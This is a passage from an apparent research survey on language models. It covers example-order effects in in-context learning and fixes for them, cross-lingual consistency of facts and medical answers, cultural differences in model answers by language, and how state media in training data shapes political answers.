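Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, trace the effect of order to particular parts of newer models. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that pair short sentences with labels. The labels are often invented, such as "foo" and "bar", so the model has to use the examples to work out what they stand for.

These parts are attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head gives every available position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. To find out what a head does, Gao and Gao either removed it or ran two nearly identical prompts and transplanted its output from one run into the other.

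The model first combines the label and the class of the preceding sentence at each label token. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers add the class information. If "foo" follows a complaint, its token comes to represent something like "complaint, foo". Replacing the complaint with a compliment changed the model's answer substantially, while replacing it with another complaint of the same length had almost no effect.

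Heads in the early layers then detect whether any label has appeared twice, and their signal helps open a gate that lets the reading heads use the memory. When no label repeats, the reading heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt by default and copy nothing useful. Qwen3-4B found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

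When Qwen3-4B reaches the new sentence, it relies heavily on two heads to identify the sentence's class. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers then compare that class with the slots and copy the labels of those that match. Their scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first slot to the last, so if both match equally well, the last gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. By themselves, the reader heads would produce a recency bias.

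Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the last label. Removing them raised Qwen's average margin (the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label) by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing 24 random heads, but it also left the model biased towards the last label. The brakes therefore reduce the model's confidence but keep its answers from following the last example.

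With twelve examples, the readers and brakes nearly cancel, and shuffling leaves the average margin unchanged. But on half of the individual prompts, shuffling moved the margin by more than one nat, which changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of at least 2.7. The average margin in these prompts was only about 0.7 nats, so a shift of that size could reverse many answers.

Nobody has looked for these heads in GPT-3, so we don't know whether its strong recency bias came from brakes that were too weak. It is also unclear how the brakes arise. Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many examples would strengthen them, but it did not. Besides correcting for order, some of the brakes reduce the model's tendency to answer from the labels' meanings when the labels are ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food".

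The account covers two-class labelling with at most twelve examples, in base models of three to four billion parameters. Gao and Gao found the same main parts in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but did not test larger ones. Their formula for how the readers divide their attention failed even when the number of examples rose only from twelve to eighteen. Worked solutions may need a different explanation, because Chung and colleagues suggest that each solution changes the path of the model's reasoning, which is quite unlike looking up a label.

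### Correcting the shift with a blank input

If order mostly shifts the probabilities, researchers can measure the shift and remove it. Zhao and colleagues do this with contextual calibration. To measure the shift, they keep the examples, replace the test input with a content-free one such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each. When the two example reviews in the prompt were "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film.", GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

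The method then divides the probabilities for each real input by those for the blank one:

score(y) = P(y | test input) / P(y | "N/A")

Suppose a review gets 58% Positive and 42% Negative. The calibrated scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for Positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. Reordering the examples changes the blank input's score, so each order needs its own correction.

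Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With four film reviews as examples, the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.2 points to 7.8. The largest model was already at 93.6% and gained less than a point. On question classification, calibration raised the smallest model's accuracy from 25.8% to 38.6%, but the standard deviation also rose slightly.

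The procedure needs no labelled data and adds only one request per prompt for each blank input. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three. The choice of blank input affects accuracy. In a film-review test with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 74.2% with "N/A", 69.1% with "the", and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) explains part of this variation. "N/A" isn't truly neutral, and on sentiment tasks it systematically biased answers towards the positive. It also doesn't reveal biases that come from the subject matter. Given random English words, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, was about equally likely to answer "hate" or "neutral", but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when the random words came from tweets used to test hate-speech detection.

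Their alternative, domain-context calibration, builds the blank inputs by drawing random words from the texts to be classified. It averages the label probabilities over M such inputs, with M = 20 in their tests:

P̄(y) = (1/M) Σ_j P(y | random text j)

It then divides by P̄(y) as before. The table shows average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, on tests for hate speech, irony and offensive language in tweets.

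| Model and number of examples | No calibration | "N/A" | Random words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-J, 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Fei and colleagues chose these tasks because the bias from subject matter was large, so gains on other tasks are likely to be smaller. The method also assumes that the model should favour no label when given a jumble of words from the task, which is reasonable when the classes are about equally common. If 95% of the tweets were hateful, the model's preference for "hate" would be useful information, and dividing by that preference would discard it.

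Neither version can fully remove the order effect. If one order of the examples makes the model rate a hostile review as more positive than a friendly one, no threshold will classify both correctly. Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to every order of two-example prompts in the largest GPT-2 model. Accuracy was much higher, but it still varied widely between prompts.

### Choosing an order without labelled data

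Lu and colleagues instead try to identify good orders and discard the rest. They noticed that most bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label. Detecting that failure requires some inputs to test, but not their correct labels.

The model supplies these itself. For each of the 24 orders of four examples, Lu and colleagues let it continue the prompt and write a new example in the same style. They discard the labels it invents, since these may be wrong, and pool the texts into a probing set D. Each order then labels the whole set. Let p_m(v) be the share of texts that get label v under order m. The global entropy score is

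GlobalE_m = − Σ_v p_m(v) ln p_m(v)

With two labels and 24 texts, an order that splits them 12 to 12 scores 0.69, while one that calls 22 of them positive scores 0.29. A second score, local entropy, uses the model's probabilities for each text. If p_im(v) is the probability of label v for text i under order m, then

LocalE_m = (1/|D|) Σ_i Σ_v − p_im(v) ln p_im(v)

where |D| is the number of texts. This score is low when the model is extremely confident about everything, which usually means that it is ignoring the input. For either score, Lu and colleagues keep the four orders with the highest values.

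Across eleven classification tasks, GlobalE improved accuracy by an average of 13% and LocalE by 9.6%. These are relative gains, so a 13% gain would raise accuracy from 60% to about 68%. On film reviews, GlobalE raised the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%, while using the correct labels to pick the four best orders would have given 86.1%. The largest GPT-3 model, whose accuracy on these reviews hardly depended on order, did not improve.

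Both scores are indirect, so a bad order can score well. A model that labelled texts at random would have a nearly perfect GlobalE, and one that gave every label equal probability would have a perfect LocalE. The scores work because bad orders usually make a model favour one label heavily. Selecting orders by these scores sometimes lowered accuracy a little, although Lu and colleagues describe it as safe. On a question-classification task, for instance, selecting by GlobalE lowered the smallest GPT-2 model's accuracy from 49.2% to 46.1%.

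The method also works only on tasks with a fixed list of labels. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that these entropy scores are undefined for open-ended writing, and that the number of possible orders soon becomes unmanageable as examples are added. That paper's benchmark includes tasks with up to 31 examples, so even a large sample would cover almost none of the orders.

### Searching with labelled data

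A developer with labelled data can measure the accuracy of each order directly on any task with a scoring rule, including mathematics. The search by Li and colleagues described earlier would have worked nearly as well with far fewer orders and questions. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach more than 98% of the accuracy of the order that proved best in hindsight. On tasks with free-form answers, 64 to 100 orders reached more than 95%. Using more than about 250 labelled questions made little difference.

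These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because an average order may score almost as well as the best one. If the best order scores 63% and an average one scores 59%, the average order already reaches 94% of the best score.

The chosen orders did not transfer between two sets of mathematics problems, so a developer has to repeat the search for each new task. They should probably repeat it for each new model too, because a good order for one GPT-2 model was close to useless for another. A developer with 250 labelled examples could also put many of them in the prompt, well mixed. For simple labelling tasks, this tends to raise accuracy and make order less important.

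### Averaging over several orders

The remaining option is to run each question with several orders and average the probabilities. Chlon and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 MMLU questions, using eight examples in 16 random orders. Averaging lowered the loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats, a real but tiny gain. Accuracy went from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong under all 16 orders, so the order of the examples did not cause most of the errors.

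Averaging helped more when the prompt contained evidence passages instead of worked examples. The gain for Qwen was 0.104 nats per token, or about an 11% higher probability for each token of the correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B it was only 0.01 nats. It seems worth measuring J on a few hundred questions before running everything 16 times.

*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* also describes Batch-ICL, a method that avoids having to choose an order. It puts each example in its own prompt, measures how much the example changes the label probabilities, and combines the results. This removes order sensitivity, but researchers have tested it only on classification. Because each prompt contains only one example, the model also cannot compare examples.

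The methods require very different amounts of computation. The table's estimates assume four examples and one generated text per order for the entropy method, and the settings discussed above for the others.

| Method | Extra requests | Data needed | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 1 to 3 per prompt | None | Yes |
| Domain-context calibration | 20 per prompt | Unlabelled texts | Yes |
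| GlobalE | About 600 per set of examples | None | No |
| Search over 64 orders | 16,000 per task | 250 labelled questions | No |
| Average over 16 orders | 15 per question | None | No, if one takes a vote |

Search takes more compute than averaging for jobs of up to a little over 1,000 questions, and less for larger ones. Developers with access to the weights can also train a model to be less sensitive to order, as Xiang and colleagues do. *PEARL* (2025) does this by training against the worst order it can find.

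Calibration takes little compute, but it is hard to apply to the newest commercial models, which often do not return token probabilities. One could estimate the bias by sending the blank input many times and counting the answers, though a model that reasons first may reply that there is nothing to classify. Voting over shuffled prompts still works, and developers who already run each question several times and take the majority answer can shuffle the examples between runs without making more requests.

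## Facts and accuracy across languages

Unlike reordering examples, translating a prompt replaces nearly all of its words. A model that answers a factual question correctly in one language should still answer it correctly in another. Researchers need the same questions in several languages to measure how often this happens, and the quality of the translations limits what they can conclude.

### Building a parallel test

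A parallel test has the same questions in every language, so a low score in one language can't come from a harder set of questions. Most of these tests are first written in English. Someone translates the questions and answer options, and a native speaker reviews the translation. Some teams add back-translation, in which a second translator who has not seen the original translates the text back into English for comparison. This can catch a lost "not" or a changed number, but a good translator may fix clumsy wording and so hide it.

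For *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) translated 11,829 difficult multiple-choice questions into 28 languages. They first corrected the English text, because an error there would spread to every translation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then translated each question and critiqued and revised its translation, and a second model flagged serious discrepancies for people to fix. To check the results, two professional translators per language rated a sample of 280 questions in 15 of the languages; the team did not use back-translation.

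On a five-point scale, the translations' average rating for accuracy was 4.90 in Korean and 4.70 in Chinese, but 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. These ratings are all high, but the lowest are in languages where models also score worst, so translation errors may explain part of a model's apparent weakness in those languages.

Suppose translation makes 5% of the questions unanswerable, and a model's accuracy on those questions falls from 80% to 10%, about the level of guessing. Its overall score drops by 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 3.5 percentage points. Its answers in the two languages also stop matching on many of these questions, which looks like inconsistency even though the model may have answered each version sensibly. An average rating above 4 doesn't show how many questions contain an error this serious.

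*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) covers 42 languages, using a mixture of professional translators, volunteers and Google Translate. Xuan and colleagues object that this makes translation quality vary between languages in ways that are hard to measure. The criticism is fair, though a single machine translator is also better at some languages than others.

A question about American history still tests knowledge of American history, even when it is translated perfectly. Singh and colleagues therefore had annotators label which questions depend on cultural knowledge. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes another solution, collecting questions from local exams. These questions suit each country better, but they differ between countries, so the scores can't be compared directly.

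### Accuracy by language

The table shows the percentage of correct answers Xuan and colleagues report for three of the strongest models they tested, all from the first half of 2025.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8 | 79.5 | 80.7 |
| French | 75.7 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Chinese | 75.5 | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| Hindi | 74.5 | 77.5 | 78.7 |
| Swahili | 71.9 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
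| Zulu | 65.0 | 67.3 | 46.4 |
| Yoruba | 53.4 | 57.0 | 49.3 |
| Wolof | 43.2 | 58.6 | 36.9 |

Translation errors could explain a gap of two or three points between English and Hindi, but hardly one of 20 to 40 points. The gaps are largest in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Xuan and colleagues give 24.3 points as the largest gap, measured between DeepSeek-R1's best and worst languages. The gap between the Qwen model's best and worst languages is 44 points.

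Some of the lower scores probably come from the scoring software. InternLM3-8B, a small model, scored 28.9% in Serbian, 22.2% in Hungarian and 0.0% in Czech. Random guessing would get about 10% on questions with up to ten options, so the software probably couldn't read the Czech replies. GPT-4o scored lower in English (59.9%) than in German (69.6%), which also seems unlikely to reflect a real difference in knowledge.

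Reasoning before answering helped most in the languages where models were weakest. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning, were level in English, but R1 was 11.3 points ahead in Wolof and 9.3 in Yoruba. The benefit isn't reliable, however, since turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's Zulu score from 17.9% to 35.2% but lowered its Yoruba score from 25.7% to 18.8%.

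Later models have narrowed the gaps. Anthropic's *multilingual support* page gives scores on a professionally translated MMLU as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 92.4% in Hindi, 78.3% in Swahili and 52.7% in Yoruba. In Anthropic's earlier table, Haiku 3.5 reached 80.1%, 64.7% and 46.1% in the same languages. Part of the improvement may come from reasoning, which Haiku 4.5 used in this test and Haiku 3.5 did not. The larger Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.1% in Spanish and 80.3% in Yoruba.

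The published figures for 2026 models are mostly averages across languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 94.0% on Global MMLU across 42 languages. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* reports 93.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on a shorter version with 16 languages. Averages this high leave little room for large gaps in most languages, but a single language could still have a bad result. If 41 languages scored 95%, the last could score 53% and the average would still be 94%.

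### How much agreement accuracy produces by itself

Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question asked in two languages. Two wrong answers count as consistent only if they match. As with agreement between wordings, higher accuracy tends to raise consistency by itself, and a model that answers every question correctly in both languages is fully consistent.

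Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 90 right in English and 70 in Swahili. If its mistakes in the two languages are unrelated, it will be right in both languages on 63% of the questions (0.9 × 0.7) and wrong in both on 3%. A third of those wrong answers will match by chance, so the model will give the same answer in both languages on 64% of the questions. But mistakes are usually related, because hard questions tend to be hard in any language. The table also gives the possible extremes.

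| | Both right | One right | Neither right | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least overlap | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Unrelated mistakes | 63 | 34 | 3 | 64 |
| Most overlap, identical mistakes | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

Accuracy alone therefore limits this model's consistency to between 60% and 80%. If accuracy rises to 95% in both languages, the range becomes 90% to 100%.

An early attempt to separate the two came from Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. Their score, RankC, compares how a model ranks all the candidate answers in two languages. If O_j is the share of candidates that the two top-j lists have in common, and there are N candidates, the score for one question is

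RankC = Σ_j w_j O_j, with w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k)

Suppose the English ranking is Vienna, Graz, Salzburg and the German ranking is Vienna, Salzburg, Graz. The overlaps between the top one, two and three answers are 1, ½ and 1. Weighting them by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a score of 0.88. Qi and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate in most languages but not more consistent by this measure.

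RankC reduces the influence of accuracy without removing it. The top position in the ranking always carries at least 63% of the weight, so a model that ranks the right answer first in both languages scores at least 0.63 however it ranks the other candidates. Like POSIX, RankC requires access to the model's probabilities.

### Separating consistency from accuracy

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, offer a test that works with the answers alone. They sort each pair of answers into one of three states: both right, one right, or neither right. They then ask how consistent a new method would be if it changed only how often each state occurs:

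expected consistency = Σ_s P_old(same answer | state s) × P_new(state s)

Here is an invented example:

| State | Old method: share of pairs | Old method: same answer | New method: share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50% | 98% | 70% |
| One right | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| Neither right | 20% | 30% | 10% |

The old method's consistency is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 56%. Using the new method's shares with the old rates of agreement gives 72%. If the new method's measured consistency is 75%, accuracy accounts for 16 points of the rise, and the remaining 3 need another explanation.

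Diskind and colleagues applied this to general facts in 13 languages, using a judge model to decide which answers were right and which pairs matched. Consistency was 49.8% when the model answered directly in the language of the question. It rose to 74.1% when the model worked through each of the 13 languages separately and combined the results into one answer. The change in accuracy alone would be expected to raise consistency to 68.1%, which is about three-quarters of the improvement. In a logistic regression that held the accuracy state fixed, the new method multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.4 (coefficient 0.89).

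The remaining 6 points are real consistency, but perhaps not a kind that users would value much. Two right answers nearly always match and a right answer can hardly match a wrong one, so unless the judge made many errors, most of the extra agreement must come from questions where both answers are wrong. In that case, the model is making the same mistake in both languages more often, which is expected when it consults the same 13 languages whatever the user speaks. Diskind and colleagues argue that predictable behaviour is useful in itself, and for some applications it is.

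Their p-values, all below 0.001, are probably too low, because one fact tested in 13 languages can produce up to 78 pairs of answers, and pairs that share an answer aren't independent. Even so, a 6-point effect in a sample of about 18,000 questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Noise and rarer facts

The test also needs a control for run-to-run noise. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) found that this noise was significantly higher in lower-resource languages, so repeating only the English prompts would underestimate the noise in those languages.

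Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly in English and a 60% chance in Yoruba. If it answers once in each language, exactly one of the answers will be correct 41% of the time. Some of that difference is noise, because two runs in the same language can also differ. Subtracting the average noise in the two languages leaves about 12 points due to the change of language, while subtracting the English noise alone would leave 31.5.

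Bandarkar and colleagues also argue that as models have improved, inconsistency has moved to harder tasks and rarer facts. Few current models would get the capital of France wrong in any major language, so the researchers looked for failures with obscure questions. These included 383 from the ECLeKTic test, which asks about topics that have a Wikipedia article in only one of its 12 languages. GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, answered 9 of the 383 correctly in all 12 languages, 202 in only some, and 172 in none.

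The same model answered none of 150 questions about prehistory correctly in all 42 languages tested. This is a strict standard, since even a model with a 95% chance of being right in each language, and unrelated mistakes, would get a question right in all 42 only about 12% of the time.

Inconsistency also depends on the kind of fact. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models the same questions repeatedly in six languages and compared the distributions of answers. The distance between two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, averaged 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for people's occupations. Some of this distance is sampling noise, since two sets of 20 answers drawn from the same fifty-fifty distribution would be about 0.1 apart.

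Many of the differences in occupation aren't errors either. A person can be both a politician and a writer, and speakers of different languages may know them for different things. A strict test of factual consistency should leave such questions out or accept every valid answer.

### Open-ended answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6

Most of these tests use short answers. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered twelve prompts three times in each of six languages (English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German), producing 216 responses. Only one prompt tested factual recall, while others asked for emotional support or a description of a rainy city, for example.

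French responses averaged 266 words and German ones 205. Baluta suggests that French speakers may be getting more information, but word counts are a poor measure of this, because German writes many compounds as one word where French uses three. The responses to a prompt about emotional support are more useful evidence. Those in all six languages advised seeking professional help, but only the German ones included the number of a national crisis line, although users in Italy or Romania would have wanted one too.

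The study provides little evidence about factual consistency. It measured similarity to the English response by shared strings of characters, so two accurate answers in different languages can score near zero. One person made all the qualitative judgements, and some are unclear. For an ambiguous prompt, the Spanish responses go straight to advice according to the results section but ask for clarification according to the discussion. All six languages are European and well represented in training data, so the larger problems seen in Yoruba or Wolof would not show up.

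### Facts that a model stores but does not retrieve

A model that answers a question wrongly in Italian may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but failed to retrieve it from an Italian question. Diskind and colleagues show that such retrieval failures are common. One of their questions asks, in Italian, where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. When the model worked through English, it gave a plausible but wrong answer, the University of Buenos Aires. It gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata, when it selected Spanish as the language to work through. It had no search engine, so the information must have come from its parameters.

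On ECLeKTic as a whole, accuracy depended on how the model approached the question:

| Approach | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct answer in the language of the question | 38.4% |
| Reasoning in that language | 44.6% |
| Working through English | 47.6% |
| Working through the language of the original article | 51.0% |
| Choosing a language after considering where the fact comes from | 53.1% |

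Reasoning alone helped, but changing the language helped more. English was not the best choice for facts recorded only in, say, Korean.

Diskind and colleagues also report that the model answered 79.3% of the questions correctly in at least one of 13 languages. Lucky guesses inflate this figure, because the model had 13 attempts at each question. A fairer baseline is 13 attempts in the original language, which produced at least one correct answer on 71.6% of the questions, about 8 points lower.

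Research on models' internals suggests why this happens. A multilingual model seems to work in three rough stages. The early layers turn the words of a particular language into more general concepts, the middle layers operate on those concepts, and the last layers turn the result into words of the required language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) found that Llama 2's middle layers often favoured the English word for an answer before the last layers switched to the right language. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, along with others specific to each.

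Even if the middle stage holds the fact, retrieval can still fail when the model processes the question or when it produces the answer. Another of Diskind's examples shows the first kind of failure, with a Japanese question about a district named after the Spanish company Preconsa. When the model worked through English, it rendered the name as "Prikon" and reported that it could find no such place. When it worked through Spanish, it recognised the name and answered correctly. At the answer stage, the model may have several candidate answers and choose differently depending on the language. Manev found that an instruction to take a German, Spanish or Bulgarian perspective usually moved English answers towards those given in that language, so the alternatives must have been available in English too.

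Bandarkar and colleagues tested the idea of shared storage by switching off parts of two mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that the router picked more often in languages where the model answered correctly than in languages where it answered incorrectly. They excluded the first and last layers and any experts used for many different questions.

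They then switched off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts and asked again. The models lost the correct answer in more than 40% of cases, so these few experts seem to help retrieve particular facts from several languages. But the models still answered correctly in the remaining cases, which suggests that they store the same fact in more than one place. The method also works only on facts that a model already gets wrong in some languages. Such facts are fragile, so almost any disturbance might make the model lose some of them.

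Knowledge is only partly shared across languages. Bandarkar and colleagues cite evidence that less common knowledge often depends on the language, which would help explain why inconsistency is now concentrated in rare facts. A model can recall a fact in many ways if it appears in thousands of documents across many languages, but it may be able to recall a fact from a single Korean article only through Korean spellings and phrases.

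### When a medical answer should differ

It can be unclear whether a medical question has one right answer for everybody. A drug's mechanism is the same in Madrid and Chicago, but treatment recommendations may differ. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. It compares an American guideline, which estimates fracture risk from bone density and a tool with about 10 variables, with one for German-speaking countries, which uses a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, age and sex. Two doctors could each follow their own guideline correctly and reach different decisions about the same patient.

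Most multilingual medical benchmarks ignore this. Their developers translate an existing exam and keep its answer key. In one case, a set of answers by Spanish doctors became the standard in several other languages. Conversely, a reviewer who excuses every difference as cultural could miss a dangerous dose.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers should rest on current science whatever the language, or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose cultural adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany chose consistency across languages, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Each of these groups had fewer than about 60 people, so the margin of error is about 13 points. Of the three medical results, only Germany's differs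 clearly from an even split.

The researchers gave 11 open models the same choice and told them to answer as members of these professions. Models playing medical professionals chose consistency, the view that a question's language should not affect the answer, 84% of the time in English but only 69% in German.

Adapting the answer to the country where the patient will be treated may be the best policy, but it isn't one of the survey's two options. The language of a question is a poor guide to the country, as it was for the beer law. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. If the country is unclear, the model can name the guideline it is following or ask where the patient lives. No existing benchmark separates medical questions that should have the same answer everywhere from those whose answers may vary by country, so a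 low consistency score in medicine can reflect both errors and correct local advice.

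## Opinions and values across languages

Questions about values and politics, such as whether to put family before career, often have no right answer. Researchers can still measure whether a model's replies change with the language of the prompt and try to find out why.

### Cultural psychology tests in Chinese and English

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave language models tests that psychologists use to compare cultures. Some measure whether a person puts the group first (an interdependent orientation) or the individual first (an independent one). Others measure whether a person explains events mainly by context (a holistic style) or by formal logic and the traits of individual people and objects (an analytic style). In studies of people, East Asians tend to be more interdependent and holistic than Westerners.

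*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers ran each measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. In one task, the models chose a pair of circles to represent how close a person is to family or colleagues, and they picked pairs with more overlap in Chinese. In another, they judged an argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. The models accepted this logically valid argument, despite its absurd conclusion, more often in English.

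Language also affected practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test with two insurance slogans, one about the customer's own peace of mind and one about the family's future. GPT leaned towards the family slogan when prompted in Chinese and the individual one when prompted in English.

Two of the researchers told Dolan that the effects are medium to large by the standards of behavioural science, but this comparison can mislead. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. In a study of people, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ. When one model answers the same items 100 times, it reflects only run-to-run noise, which can be tiny, so a small difference can produce a large d. For example, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive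 Paradigms*, asked models how often they would ideally feel various calm emotions. The average rating was 4.72 in Chinese and 4.93 in English, on a scale with a maximum of 5. The difference was about a fifth of a point, but d was 0.92, which counts as large.

### Do the tendencies hold up in other models?

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that Lu, Song and Zhang's tests had only 4 to 12 items per task, a shortage that extra runs cannot make up for. They tested eight newer models on 30 to 60 items per experiment. The original items had not been released, so they wrote new ones based on the same psychological scales. Averaged over the models, language had no significant effect in any of the four main experiments. Sun and Wang conclude that the reported tendencies are fragile products of particular models and tasks. They sent their criticisms to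 the journal that had published the original paper, and the journal replied that the criticisms did not challenge the paper's conclusions strongly enough.

The paper's results are more consistent with a language effect than this conclusion suggests. Language had a significant effect in seven of the 32 combinations of eight models and four experiments. If language had no real effect, one or two significant results would be expected at the usual 5% threshold. GPT-4.1 accounted for two of the seven.

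The design of one experiment may also have removed much of the difference that Sun and Wang were looking for. They told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, and Lu, Song and Zhang had found that a similar instruction made GPT's English answers resemble its Chinese ones.

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 on eight tasks in English and Chinese, with 100 runs of each model in each language. Some results went in the expected direction. For example, when the models explained why an employee kept arriving late, Chinese prompts raised their ratings of collective causes from 2.93 to 3.05 on a seven-point scale. Other results went in the opposite direction. Psychologists have found that East Asians mention more background details when they describe a picture, but the models mentioned more objects in English.

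In one task, the model picks the two most closely related items from a group such as seagull, sky and dog. Pairing the seagull with the sky is typical of a holistic style, and pairing it with the dog is typical of an analytic one. The average holistic score for GPT-4o and ERNIE was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04) because the two models changed in opposite directions. Switching from English to Chinese raised GPT-4o's score from 7.30 to 8.90 and lowered ERNIE's from 6.78 to 5.30. Opposite changes could also cancel out in Sun and Wang's averages over eight models.

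The evidence supports only the claim that particular models answer some psychological questionnaires differently in Chinese and English. There is no good evidence that Chinese prompts make language models in general more holistic or interdependent. The original researchers may agree. In January 2026, Zhang and Lu told Dolan that models don't have culture the way humans do, and advised caution about generalising beyond the two versions they had tested.

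### From state media to model answers

Language effects are larger and more consistent for some political questions, and researchers have made more progress in tracing their cause. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments affect commercial models by shaping their training text. They support this with six studies, five of them about China.

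The first study looked for text from the Chinese state in training data. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, for long passages that overlapped with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web.

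Waight and colleagues point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison counts copies of state text anywhere on the web, but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they looked for copied text from both sources, the ratio was 12 to 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state text. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of that text, gave five models the first ten words, and checked whether the continuation closely matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the developers trained on such text, but memorising a phrase does not mean that a model will express the opinion in it.

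In the third study, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and trained it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web pages without the state text. They asked each version 144 political questions in Chinese and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

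Training on general web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less so. The effect of the scripted news is therefore better measured against models trained on the other two sets than against the original model. The scripted news also changed answers in English, but its effect was strongest in Chinese.

The fourth study compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated each pair of answers into one language so that the judges could not tell which prompt had produced which. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages measure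 how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight difference that appeared every time would produce a figure of 100%.

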